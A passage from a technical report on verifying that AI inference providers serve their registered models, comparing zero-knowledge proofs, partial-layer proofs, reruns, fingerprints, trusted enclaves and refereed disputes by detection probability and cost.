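The missing security details are a bigger problem for an auditor. noze points out that the post omits the proof system, its finite field and any soundness analysis, so outsiders can't check the company's claim of 100-bit security. On 12 August, third parties also had no means of rerunning the tests. In November, Infobae reported that Attestable still had not published its code, and Xia and colleagues noted that its figures came from a company blog and were not peer reviewed.

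Attestable's claimed speed is plausible. FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second with about 17 billion active weights per token, or roughly 1.9 trillion weight uses a second. If Gemma 4 31B uses all its weights for every token, Attestable's figures correspond to between 1.6 and 2.4 trillion on the same type of processor. But auditors cannot rely on fast proofs that might be easy to forge, and nobody outside Attestable can rule this out until the company publishes its proof system.

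### Faster software and hardware

Speeding up one step of a proof helps only as much as that step's share of the total time allows. If a step takes a share s of the time and a new chip makes it k times faster, the whole proof becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times faster. In zkLLM, computing the witness took 44% of the time at 2,048 tokens. Even a chip that did this instantly would make the proof only about 1.8 times faster. A system called Chimera shows the same effect in practice. It made sumchecks about eight times faster on a graphics processor, but whole proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster.

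Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty designs for speeding up proofs with graphics processors, programmable chips and custom chips. Only three reported tests on neural networks, all older types of image network. Nine of the twenty mainly accelerate two operations, sums of elliptic-curve points and a variant of the Fourier transform, while provers for large language models rely heavily on sumchecks and lookups. The speed-ups chip designers advertise, often several hundred times over an ordinary processor, therefore can't be carried over to these provers.

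Custom chips also take years to develop. Within a few years, proof systems have moved towards hash-based commitments and much smaller finite fields, so a chip designed for an older method could be obsolete before it ships. Reusing the AI chips that providers already own looks more promising. TensorZKP, a 2026 system, does finite-field arithmetic on the matrix units of a graphics processor. Its paper reports a 36-fold speed-up over a prover that uses only the processor's ordinary units, but does not include a test on a neural network.

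Improving the software isn't always easy either. Xia and colleagues made four successive changes to zkLLM and timed the proof of one layer after each. Keeping the program running between steps saved 2.3 seconds, and no longer writing intermediate values to disk saved 1.3. A method for elliptic-curve sums that was meant to be faster added 1.3 seconds, and a new way of computing the witness added 2.2. Together, the four changes cut the proof time from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

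Changing the model that the provider serves may save more. If customers' answers come from an integer model whose numbers fit the proof system's field, the chip's matrix units can produce the witness during an ordinary run. The provider would not have to repeat the calculation in slow field arithmetic, but it would have to store the intermediate values or recompute them for the sampled requests.

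## Proving only some layers of a sampled inference

If full proofs take too much computing, a provider can prove only part of each sampled inference. The auditor draws reports from the day's list as before, then draws a few parts of each inference for the provider to prove. Each proof takes less computing, but a check can miss a false statement in a report it examines.

### Committing to the values between chunks

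Lim and Yong cut an inference into *chunks*, which are consecutive stretches of the calculation. Each transformer layer adds to the residual stream twice, and they cut after each addition. This gives two chunks per layer, plus three for the steps before the first layer and after the last. TinyLlama has 22 layers, so it has 47 chunks, and Llama-2-70B has 80 layers and 163 chunks.

1. The provider runs the registered model and keeps the values at every boundary between chunks.
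2. It commits to all of these boundaries. Neighbouring chunks share one commitment, so a chunk's output can't differ from the next chunk's input.
3. A challenge selects s chunks at random. It must come after the commitments, for the same reason as with the day's list.
4. The provider proves the selected chunks, and always the first and last chunks too.
5. The auditor works out the division into chunks for itself, confirms that the provider has proved exactly the required ones, and verifies each proof.

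The first chunk ties the calculation to the recorded input, and the last ties it to the recorded answer. Without proofs of these two chunks, the provider could prove that it did the arithmetic correctly for some other request.

Lim and Yong timed five settings on the same TinyLlama inference, with a text of at most eight tokens.

| Random chunks | Chunks proved | Committing and proving | Proof size | Verification |
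|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 62.5 s | 0.07 MiB | 0.9 s |
| 2 | 4 | 159.1 s | 1.25 MiB | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 7 | 276.8 s | 1.77 MiB | 1.7 s |
| 10 | 12 | 324.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 3.7 s |
| 45 | 47 | 1,256.1 s | 25.98 MiB | 17.7 s |

Proving seven chunks took 22% of the time needed for all 47. Each row is a single run with its own draw, and some chunks take much longer to prove than others. The five drawn chunks seem to have been slower than average. The 45 chunks between the two ends took about 26.5 seconds each on average, so proving a typical draw of five plus the two ends should take about 195 seconds.

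### The chance of catching a false chunk

A chunk is false if its committed output is not what the registered weights give on its committed input. Suppose b of the M chunks in the draw are false. The chance that the auditor draws at least one of them is

c = 1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

which is the hypergeometric formula from the sampling of reports. With a single false chunk it reduces to s/M. For TinyLlama with five random chunks, that is 5/45, or 11%.

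The chance is much lower in Lim and Yong's test on Llama-2-70B. They completed one run, again with room for only eight tokens, on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory. An earlier attempt on a machine with 503 gigabytes failed while loading the model. The model's weights take up about 560 gigabytes as integers and would take another 2.24 terabytes as field elements, so the software kept the integers on disk and converted and committed to a few at a time. Registration took 5.4 hours. Committing to all the boundaries and proving five of the 163 chunks then took 1,259 seconds, and verification took 46.3 seconds. The slow integer inference took nearly all the rest of the request time, and the proof took less than 3% of the total. Lim and Yong did not try to prove all 163 chunks.

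Only three of the five chunks were chosen at random, so a single false chunk had a 3/161 chance of detection, or 1.9%. Twenty random chunks would raise this to 12%. With three, an auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same corruption for a 50% chance of detecting it, and 160 for a 95% chance.

Those 160 audits make sense if the provider falsifies one chunk in each of many reports and the auditor checks 160 of them. Examining a single suspicious report takes less proving if the auditor draws different chunks each time. Proving 153 different chunks gives a 95% chance of finding the false one, and proving all 161 makes it certain, whereas drawing three chunks 160 times means proving 480, many of them repeatedly. Lim and Yong's design lets the auditor demand more chunks under the same commitments, if someone has required the provider to keep the intermediate values.

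### Combining the two draws

A check exposes a false report only if the auditor draws a false report and then draws one of its false chunks. If a share p of reports are false and the auditor catches each one it checks with probability c, a single check finds a falsehood with probability pc. All n checks pass with probability at most (1 − pc)^n, so the auditor needs

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − pc).

A full proof has c = 1, which gives back the earlier formula.

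The table applies this to TinyLlama, for a false-report rate of 1% and 95% confidence. It uses measured proving times of 276.8 seconds per partial proof and 1,256.1 seconds per full proof.

| Proofs | False chunks among the 45 | Chance of catching a checked false report | Checks needed | Total proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 1 | 11% | 2,695 | 207 hours |
| Partial | 2 | 21% | 1,411 | 108 hours |
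| Partial | 3 | 30% | 985 | 76 hours |
| Partial | 10 | 73% | 407 | 31 hours |
| Partial | 45 | 100% | 299 | 23 hours |
| Full | Any number | 100% | 299 | 104 hours |

If a provider falsifies one chunk per report, partial proofs take about twice as long in total as full proofs. The two methods take equally long at about two false chunks, and partial proofs take less than a quarter as long if every chunk is false.

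The result for one false chunk is poor partly because the drawn chunks take unusually long to prove. At a more typical 195 seconds per proof, the total would be 146 hours, still 40% longer than for full proofs. Drawing more chunks doesn't bring the total below that for full proofs, because the chance of catching a single false chunk rises only in proportion to the number drawn, while every check also needs a fixed amount of time for the commitments and the two end chunks. The provider may also have to rerun each inference to recover its intermediate values. This took 88 seconds for TinyLlama, which would add 66 hours to 2,695 partial proofs but only 7 hours to 299 full ones.

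The auditor doesn't know how many chunks a cheater would falsify, so it has to say which kind of false report its bound covers. After 299 clean partial proofs, it can state a 1% bound on the share of reports that are false in every chunk, but only a 9% bound on the share with a single false chunk.

### Changed answers and cheaper models

A provider may need only one false chunk to change the answer. If it changes the answer after committing to the boundaries, it will be caught, because it always has to prove the last chunk. Before committing, however, it can run the model honestly almost to the end, replace the last values it will commit to with ones that lead to the answer it wants, and compute the last chunk correctly from those. Only the chunk just before the replaced values is then false. Lim and Yong don't claim that a provider can reach every answer this way, but they treat a single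 false chunk as the worst case. Replacing values in the middle of an otherwise honest run makes two chunks false, one on each side.

Deviations that save computing usually affect more chunks. Skipping a layer makes both of its chunks false, so a provider that skipped four of TinyLlama's 22 layers would have eight false chunks. Five random chunks would include at least one of them 64% of the time. If a provider used coarser weights throughout, nearly every chunk would be false, so checking one random chunk would almost always detect the change.

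However, the provider could hide a cheaper model from this test if it commits to the boundaries only after learning which reports are in the sample. It could then run the registered model on just those reports and falsify one late chunk so that the calculation ends with the cheaper model's answer. The auditor's chance of catching such a report would fall from nearly 100% to 11%.

To rule this out, the provider would have to commit to the boundary values of every request as it serves them, and include those commitments in the day's list. It would then have to run each chunk correctly at that time or leave it false, so it could save much computing only by leaving many chunks false. As a rough guide to the added time, *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that committing to the output of every layer and preparing the openings for one audit took 98.6 milliseconds,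 about 1% of the 10.2 seconds that the inference took with a 13-billion-parameter model. The share would probably be higher on a server that batches requests. Full proofs need no such commitments, because a false answer fails whatever intermediate values the provider chooses.

Partial proofs also raise the penalty needed to deter cheating. The earlier condition for cheating not to pay, g < fF, becomes

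g < fcF,

because the provider pays only when the auditor catches it. With a gain of $0.01 per false report and 299 checks in a million, the penalty had to exceed $33. With Llama-2-70B and one false chunk, it has to exceed about $1,800. A single false chunk saves hardly any computing, so a provider that risks it is probably after something worth more than a cent.

### Packing several requests into one proof

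For short texts, proving time depends mostly on the model's weights. When Lim and Yong doubled TinyLlama's text from 8 to 16 tokens, proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. They therefore put several requests in one longer text and proved them together.

A mask prevents the tokens of one request from attending to those of another. To test it, Lim and Yong replaced the contents of all neighbouring requests and found that the remaining request's output did not change. The auditor checks each request's prompt and answer at its place in the combined text.

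When each request had space for 16 tokens and the proof covered two random chunks plus the two ends, a single proof took 99.0 seconds for one request, 116.4 for three, 144.3 for six and 181.9 for twelve. Proving three requests separately took 295.6 seconds. Lim and Yong estimated the time for twelve separate proofs by multiplying 99 seconds by twelve. The result, 1,188 seconds, is 6.5 times as long as the shared proof took. The saving was smaller in a simulated service where twelve requests arrived in three groups. Proving took 30.6 seconds per request there, compared with 15.2 when all twelve shared one proof.

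Longer requests would benefit much less from packing. Each extra 16-token request added about 7.5 seconds. If this time grows in proportion to length, proving a request of 1,000 tokens would take about 470 seconds for its tokens and 90 for the weights. Packing reduces only the time spent on the weights, so it could cut the total by at most about a sixth.

The twelve requests also share one draw of chunks. If the provider falsifies the same chunk in all twelve, a random draw of two chunks out of 45 has a 4.4% chance of including it. Twelve separate proofs, each with its own draw, would have a 42% chance of including it at least once. Lim and Yong warn that multiplying the number of packed requests by the chance of detection for one request overstates the auditor's opportunities to catch a cheat.

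If the provider decides which requests to pack together, the auditor can safely count each pack as only one check. The provider could gather all its false reports into 1% of the packs and falsify the same chunk throughout those packs. The auditor would then need 6,739 packed proofs for a 95% chance of catching it, the same number as with separate proofs. Each packed proof takes almost twice as long as a separate one, so packing would increase the total proving time from 185 hours to 340.

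Random grouping would make packing worthwhile. When 1% of reports are false, a random pack of twelve rarely contains more than one false report, so sharing a draw loses little. The auditor would need 592 packs, which would take 30 hours to prove. But if reports are grouped at random after the draw, the provider has to prove them in different places from where it served them. In Lim and Yong's prototype, a request's answer can depend on its place, so an honest provider might be unable to prove its own reports. The auditor could use this method only with a registered model that gives a request the same answer in every place.

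### Other ways to choose the layers

In *PrivaDE*, the verifier draws m of the N inputs and s of the L layers for each. If a share ρ of the inputs is corrupted, the chance of detection is at least

Σ [C(Nρ, k) · C(N(1 − ρ), m − k) / C(N, m)] · [1 − ((L − s)/L)^k], summing over k.

The first bracket is the probability that the sample contains exactly k corrupted inputs. The second is the probability of catching at least one of them if each has a single false layer. Suppose ten of 100 inputs are corrupted and the verifier checks six of the ten layers for each of 25 inputs. The verifier then has about an 81% chance of detecting corruption, although the prover proves only 15% of the layer evaluations. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − pc)^n with p = 0.1, c = 0.6 and n = 25, gives 79%.

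The bound in *PrivaDE* requires a fresh draw of layers for each input, but the protocol's description specifies one set of layers for all inputs. With a shared set, as in a packed proof, a prover could put every falsehood in the same layer, and the chance of detection in this example could never exceed 60%, however many inputs the verifier checked. *PrivaDE* can tolerate a moderate detection rate because it computes a score from many inputs together, so corrupting one input changes the score little. An auditor checking individual answers does not have this protection.

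Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, makes a separate zero-knowledge proof for each layer. Unlike Lim and Yong, Wang adds random values to the boundary commitments, so the commitments reveal nothing about the data. However, Wang timed proofs of a complete layer only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, compared with 768 in GPT-2.

An auditor that verifies a random set S of the L layers catches a single false layer with probability |S|/L, and repeated audits raise this chance as described earlier. If the auditor also samples from the steps before the first layer and after the last, the denominator should be L + 2. Wang suggests deriving the set from a hash of the provider's commitments, which would let the provider try new commitments until the set omitted the false layer.

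Wang also tests ranking layers by *Fisher information*, a measure of how strongly the output depends on a layer's weights. When half of GPT-2's layers are proved, the top-ranked ones account for 64.7% of the model's total sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random choice. For TinyLlama the figures are 86.0% and 79.3%. A ranking can help find accidental faults, but a provider that knows it can put its false chunk in a layer that the auditor never checks, so Wang calls the method an efficiency tool, not a security guarantee.

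Baser and colleagues mix the two approaches. With probability γ, the verifier checks layers ranked by their likely effect on the output, and otherwise it checks random layers. Every layer has some chance of selection as long as γ is below 1 and the verifier's budget is large enough to check any single layer. They tested this against a prover that knew the policy. Of the attacks that changed the output, 10.6% escaped detection under purely random selection and 4.0% under purely ranked selection. When they also counted attacks that left the output unchanged, the escape rate was 20% for random selection and 100% for ranked selection.

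The auditor's conclusion needs a bound that holds for any attack, and random selection gives one. Ranked selection may look better for an audit because an attack that leaves the output unchanged does not make a report false, but the 4.0% depends on the attacks that Baser and colleagues tried, and a provider could look for better ones.

TensorCommitments also samples within each selected layer. The verifier recomputes k of the layer's values from the weights and compares them with the committed ones. If it selects a false layer with probability q, and a share w of that layer's values are wrong by more than a set tolerance, it detects the falsehood with probability at least

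q[1 − (1 − w)^k],

apart from the negligible chance that the prover breaks the commitments. With q = 0.5 and k = 20, this is 44% if a tenth of the values are wrong, but only 1% if one in a thousand is. A chunk proof covers every value in its chunk and avoids this further loss.

The verifier in TensorCommitments needs the weights, so the method doesn't suit a provider that keeps them secret. The method also tolerates rounding differences, which a provider could exploit. Lim and Yong cite networks that Zamir constructed in 2026, in which the small deviations that a tolerance allows at each layer can steer the final result.

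## Setting the budget and comparing proofs with cheaper checks

If the auditor demands n full proofs from a window of N requests, the provider's extra work is worth nR inferences, where R is the proving ratio. As a share of the cost of all inference in the window, the overhead is

nR/N.

With 299 checks, a million requests and an R of 1,000, proving adds 30% to the cost of inference. With ten million requests it adds 3%, because the number of checks stays the same. When requests differ in length, the formula still works on average, as long as R is the average cost of a proof divided by the average cost of an inference. It underestimates the cost if the auditor deliberately samples more of the long requests.

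The table shows the overhead at 95% confidence when every check passes.

| False-report rate to rule out | Requests in the window | R = 100 | R = 1,000 | R = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 6% | 59% |
| 5% | 10,000,000 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 30% | 298% | 2,980% |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 3% | 30% | 299% |
| 1% | 10,000,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 30% | 300% | 3,000% |
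| 0.1% | 10,000,000 | 3% | 30% | 300% |

FlashProve's R is about 100, while older systems have an R in the thousands. A provider with a million requests a day could therefore probably afford a 1% bound with FlashProve, but not with the older systems.

An auditor can also start from a budget. If proofs may add at most a share B to the cost of inference, the provider can make BN/R of them, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 3R/(BN) on the false-report rate. Multiplying by N gives the number of false reports that could remain undetected:

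3R/B.

The number of false reports the auditor can rule out does not depend on N. With an R of 100 and a budget of 1%, it is 30,000 a day, whether the provider serves two million requests or 200 million. With the same percentage budget, a larger provider gets a tighter upper bound on its rate of false reports, but it could still hide the same number.

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. That budget has to cover all the verification equipment, not only proofs. Even if proofs could use the whole budget, 1% of the inference cost of a million requests would buy only 100 proofs at an R of 100, for a bound of 3%, or ten proofs at an R of 1,000, for a bound of 26%.

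### Costs that do not shrink with the sample

Some costs are the same whether the auditor checks ten reports or 10,000. Adding them gives

overhead = nR/N + s + F/N,

where s is the extra cost of serving each request in a form that the provider can prove, as a share of the normal cost, and F is the day's fixed work, measured in inferences.

The largest of these may be s. If the integer model costs 20% more to serve than the floating-point model it replaces, the audit adds 20% to the cost of every request. The total added serving cost is nearly seven times the cost of 299 proofs at an R of 100.

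F includes registration. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, as long as about 18,700 inferences of an eighth of a second each. At a million requests a day, registering a new version every week adds about 0.3% to the provider's computing time. Registering one every day adds 1.9%, almost as much as the proofs themselves.

An ordinary computer can commit to the list in seconds, since a Merkle tree over a million reports takes about two million short hashes. The provider must also store whatever a later proof needs. For an integer model that always gives the same result, this is only the text, the salt and the random numbers, because the provider can recompute everything else. At about 4 kilobytes per request, the records take up 4 gigabytes a day, or about 1.5 terabytes a year.

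Long storage also helps because, as Cankaya notes, forged records would have to pass future zero-knowledge proofs as well as today's checks. If the provider keeps the old records and every registered version of the weights, an auditor could draw a second, larger sample from an old list once proofs take less compute.

### GPU-hours and the queue of proofs

On a pessimistic estimate, zkLLM takes 25.5 minutes to prove 2,048 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model, so 299 proofs take 127 GPU-hours. Serving a million such requests at 0.19 seconds each takes about 53 GPU-hours, so the audit would use more than twice as much GPU time as the service. FlashProve would need about 45 minutes on one processor for 299 proofs of 1,024 tokens, while serving a million requests of that length takes about 35 GPU-hours.

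The slow case needs more than five processors working around the clock. With six, each day's proofs take 21 hours and finish before the next sample arrives. With five, they take 25.4 hours, so the delay grows by 1.4 hours a day. If the rules allow seven days for each proof, the provider will begin to miss the deadline after about 100 days, and the auditor will then count true reports as failures.

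The queue may therefore grow after a draw with many long requests, for example, but it must shrink again before the oldest proof is due. The provider should buy capacity for more than the average load. The auditor also has a queue, though a smaller one, because verifying 299 FlashProve proofs one after another takes about 85 minutes.

### Rerunning the sample

If another party may hold the weights, it can simply rerun the sampled requests, but floating-point reruns don't always match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different replies.

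Token-DiFR measures how far a reply departs from the rerun. The software used in the paper adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the random seed can repeat this process. Suppose the best token in the rerun has a total of 14.2. If the provider's token has a total of 14.1, rounding could easily explain the difference, but it probably couldn't explain a total of 9.0. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

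When the provider was honest, more than 98% of its tokens exactly matched the verifier's. The test could reliably distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit original within 300 tokens. Storing the key-value cache in 8 bits, a subtler change, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Rerunning a request takes little compute. The verifier processes the finished reply in one pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as fast as generating it. Even if a rerun took as much compute as the original, 299 reruns would add only 0.03% to the compute for a million requests. A budget of 1% would cover 10,000 reruns, giving a bound of 0.03%, or 100 proofs, giving a bound of 3%.

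However, Token-DiFR doesn't support the same conclusion as a proof, because it gives one verdict per batch and works best on batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. It will quickly catch a provider that uses coarser weights for every request. If the provider uses them for only one request in a hundred, the suspicious gaps are mixed with ordinary tokens from the other 99 and are harder to detect. The formulas for the false-report rate also require a verdict on each report, and a single short reply may not contain enough tokens for Token-DiFR to give one.

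With exact arithmetic, the verifier could rerun the model and would only have to compare the two replies. Karvonen and colleagues cite 2025 work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, which showed that suitable software can make reruns identical when the hardware, program and model stay fixed. A registered integer model should make identical reruns easier to achieve, and it would also suit later proofs.

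Karvonen and colleagues state that their methods can't verify a provider that keeps its weights secret. Cankaya tries to address this with a sealed evaluation room. The provider puts the sampled records and the model into the room, and only a result in an agreed format comes out. Both sides rely on the room, the verifier to get a correct result and the provider to keep everything else secret. Machines from different supply chains repeat the calculation and compare results, so neither side has to trust the other's chips. The cost of guards, inspections and separate machines does not depend on the sample size.

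### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A verifier can detect a changed model from far fewer tokens if the provider also records some of the model's internal values. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, records the positions and sizes of the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer. Activation-DiFR, proposed by Karvonen and colleagues, condenses thousands of internal values into a few numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model, condenses the values in the same way and measures the distance between its numbers and the provider's.

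Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and used 25% to 75% less data than earlier fingerprints for the same accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold fails to detect changes as small as a switch to lower-precision weights. When they calibrated a threshold for each setting, TOPLOC's fingerprints detected 4-bit weights well.

The provider has to record fingerprints for every request before it learns which requests are sampled. At 5 to 20 bytes per token, a million requests a day of 1,000 tokens each produce 5 to 20 gigabytes of fingerprints daily.

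Unlike Token-DiFR, fingerprints also can't show that the registered model wrote the text, only that it processed it. A provider could have a cheap model write the reply, then run the registered model over it once to get valid fingerprints. This seems to save money, judging by Karvonen and colleagues' own figures for processing speed, although they argue that it saves nothing because the provider still has to run the registered model. If one pass over a finished text costs a fifth to a third as much as generating it, and the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the registered one, the provider would pay 30% to 43% of what it costs to generate the reply honestly.

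### Opening a few values of a committed run

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that requires neither a full proof nor a rerun. The provider commits to the inference's *trace*, which is the set of all its intermediate values. The verifier picks one output value at random and asks for all the values and weights that feed into it. The verifier recomputes the output value, then picks one of its inputs at random and checks that input the same way, repeating until it has followed a path back to the prompt.

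The path matters because different models can look alike in their early layers, so a check at a single random place could easily land where they barely differ. When Anchuri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, the average difference rose from about 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last.

Committing to a trace took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof for the same model took 388.3 seconds on the same machine. The openings totaled about 3.4 megabytes, and the verifier took 12 milliseconds to check them.

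The advantage is much smaller in a sampled audit because the provider has to commit to every request's trace before the draw, as with the boundary values in partial proofs. A million commitments take 1.6 hours, compared with 32 hours for 299 zkLLM proofs, so the time saving is about twentyfold instead of 67,000-fold. The traces are also large, at about 100 megabytes each in the timing test (192 tables of 64 by 4,096 values, at two bytes per value). For a million requests a day, the provider would have to store about 100 terabytes daily unless it could reproduce each trace exactly on demand.

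Security is a more serious problem. Anchuri and colleagues have good evidence that their method catches a provider that runs a different model and submits that model's trace. They also tried to forge traces for Llama-2-7B by optimisation, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. But if a provider alters a single value in a layer of width w, a random path misses it with probability 1 − 1/w. With a width of 4,096, the auditor would need about 12,300 paths through one report for a 95% chance of finding the alteration, and the openings would total about 42 gigabytes. Anchuri and colleagues leave open the problem of security against such arbitrary cheating in language models.

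The openings also reveal weights, which make up about half of each 3.4-megabyte answer. At 300 checks a day, the auditor would receive roughly 500 megabytes of a 14-gigabyte model daily. The method therefore suits cases where the weights are public or the provider trusts the auditor with them.

### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that hides its data from the machine's owner and signs a statement about which program it runs. The provider can run a check there without showing anyone the weights, but the auditor has to trust the chip maker and the enclave's design.

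*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, which runs inference on ordinary graphics processors and uses enclaves only for checking. The client then samples blocks of layers, much as in partial proofs, but an enclave reruns each sampled block instead of the provider proving it. This allows checks on models too large for an enclave's memory, since single blocks fit. Like partial proofs, the method is weak when only one block is false.

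Hashing the boundary values takes time for every request, whether or not the client checks it. Jin and colleagues split each table of values into pieces and hashed the pieces in parallel on the graphics processor, but recording still added 11% to 36% to the time for fine-tuning two language models. Fine-tuning involves more data per step than inference, so these figures are only a rough indication of the time recording would add in an inference audit.

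The enclave's arithmetic rounds differently from the graphics processor's, so AFTUNE has to tolerate small differences between their results. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, these differences are so large that an attacker can hide changes within the tolerance. The differences are a thousand to ten thousand times smaller with 32-bit numbers.

A provider can instead run all its inference inside enclaves on newer graphics processors. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra running time at about 15%. At a million requests a day, 299 proofs take less computation than enclaves would add in a day if R is below about 500. At ten million requests, the threshold is about 5,000. Enclaves give the auditor a signed statement about every answer, which would expose even a single false report. But one successful attack on the hardware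 could make all of these statements worthless, and Chan and colleagues cite earlier enclave attacks such as Foreshadow as a reason not to rely on hardware alone.

### Disputes between two providers

A system called Verde uses refereed disputes, in which two operators run the same request and a referee steps in only if their answers differ. The referee first compares the operators' values after the middle layer. If they match, the disagreement began in a later layer, and otherwise it began at or before that one. Each comparison halves the layers left to search, so in a model with 80 layers, seven comparisons are enough to find where the operators first differ. The referee then narrows the search to one operation within that layer and recomputes only that operation.

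Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol of this kind in which the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size. It requires one extra inference for each sampled request. Xia and colleagues note that it needs only one honest operator among several, but that a single outsider can't verify the result later. Both operators need the weights and the prompt, so this could work for a public model, or for a secret one that the developer already licenses to a second company. The audit fails if the two operators collude.

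The table compares the methods for a provider with a secret model. It gives the cost of one check in inferences.

| Check | What the auditor must trust | What others see | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and its software | No weights | About 100 to several thousand | None if the provider serves the registered integer model |
| Rerun | Whoever reruns the request | Weights, prompts and seeds | 1 or less | None with exact arithmetic; otherwise they depend on the threshold |
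| Fingerprint | Whoever reruns the request | Weights and prompts | 1 or less, plus fingerprints for every request | They depend on the threshold |
| Openings of a trace | That a cheat's trace differs in many places | Some weights in every check | Very small, but a commitment for every request | They depend on the tolerance for rounding |
| Rerun in an enclave | The chip maker | Only the result | A part of one inference on slower hardware, plus hashes for every request | They depend on the tolerance for rounding |
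| Refereed dispute | At least one of the two operators | Weights and prompts, to the second operator | About 1 | None with exact arithmetic |

### What false alarms do to the bound

If a check wrongly rejects a true report with probability φ, then n checks of an honest provider produce nφ false alarms on average. With 299 checks a day and a φ of 1%, that is about three false alarms a day, and a rule that allows no failures would fail an honest provider on about 19 days out of 20.

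To get a useful bound, the auditor has to separate the two causes of an alarm. If the check catches a false report with probability c, the overall alarm rate is

a = pc + (1 − p)φ,

and solving for the false-report rate gives

p = (a − φ) / (c − φ).

If three of the 299 checks raise an alarm, the 95% upper bound on a is 2.6%, as in the earlier table of failed checks. If φ is exactly 1% and the check catches every false report, p is at most (0.026 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 1.6%. An auditor who doesn't trust the figure for φ should count every alarm as a false report and state a bound of 2.6%.

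A larger sample can restore the 1% bound. With 1,633 checks and a limit of 23 alarms, a provider with a false-report rate of 1% would pass at most 5% of the time, while an honest one would pass on about 19 days out of 20. Rerunning 1,633 requests adds less than 0.2% to the compute needed for a million, so even fairly noisy reruns take much less compute than 299 exact proofs.

A provider benefits if the auditor overestimates the false-alarm rate φ. If both sides accept a φ of 1% but the true figure is 0.1%, the provider can falsify about 0.9% of its reports and still cause only the expected number of alarms. Measuring φ also requires sampling. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest runs without a single alarm. An auditor who wants no more than one false alarm a month from 299 daily checks would need nearly 27,000 such runs.

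Those honest runs have to cover the machines that the provider actually uses. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that hides a few tokens in an encrypted request and compares the model's scores for them with scores computed in advance. Repeated honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on the paper's measure, while the smallest change tested, a single step of fine-tuning, produced a difference of at least 471. The recommended threshold of 15 to 20 would therefore have made no errors on these runs. However, the honest runs varied only in the number of requests that the processor handled together.

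Karvonen and colleagues also varied the type of processor and the serving software. For one model, an honest run on different software differed from the reference about as much as a run with 8-bit storage in attention. They concluded that users have to decide which differences to accept, and left that software out of their main definition of honest behaviour. A threshold set in one data centre could therefore cause frequent false alarms in another.

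Cankaya worries that cheating becomes less risky if a provider can always blame an alarm on a malfunction, but also that an agreement between states would soon collapse if the verifier treats every software bug as a deliberate violation. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms beforehand and to agree on a series of steps that disclose progressively more and end with a finding of either error or intent.

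### Proving only what is sampled or disputed

Some designs combine lightweight checks on every request with a few proofs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes IMMACULATE, the anonymous-purchase scheme mentioned earlier, as one of these. Each sampled inference carries a full proof and a chain of hashes binds the others, so the average overhead per request grows with the sampling rate n/N, as in the formula nR/N.

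Chan and colleagues' design, Optimistic TEE-Rollups, has three layers. An enclave signs each answer, so the customer can use it at once. For a limited time, anyone who reruns the request and gets a different answer can start a refereed dispute. The system also requires zero-knowledge proofs for some randomly chosen requests, in case someone has broken into the enclave.

The cost figures for this last layer are inconsistent. Chan and colleagues give the average cost of a request as the cost of running it in the enclave plus ρ times the cost of a proof, with ρ at about 0.01. They also put the proving ratio well above 1,000. Even at 1,000, the proofs alone would cost ten times as much as the inference, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of 99% of normal throughput. Their pseudocode requires fewer proofs, because it selects each batch with probability ρ and then proves only one request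 from a selected batch. With 100 requests per batch, this means one proof per 10,000 requests on average and an overhead of 10%. The results come from simulations, which put the extra cost at $0.07 per query, or $70,000 a day for a million daily requests.

A provider with a secret model could use less compute by combining enclaves and proofs. Suppose an enclave reruns 3,000 of the day's million reports and wrongly rejects one in a thousand. The provider then proves the roughly three rejected reports, plus 59 others that the auditor draws separately from the whole list. If a rerun takes as much compute as the original inference and R is 100, the total is equivalent to about 9,200 inferences, or 0.9% of the day's compute. Even if each enclave rerun took ten times as much compute, the total would be 3.6%.

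When every check passes, the auditor can state that the false-report rate is below 0.1% if the enclave works as intended, and below 5% even if somebody has broken it. Reaching the 0.1% bound with proofs alone would add 30% overhead. This again requires the provider to serve the registered integer model.

### When to choose proofs

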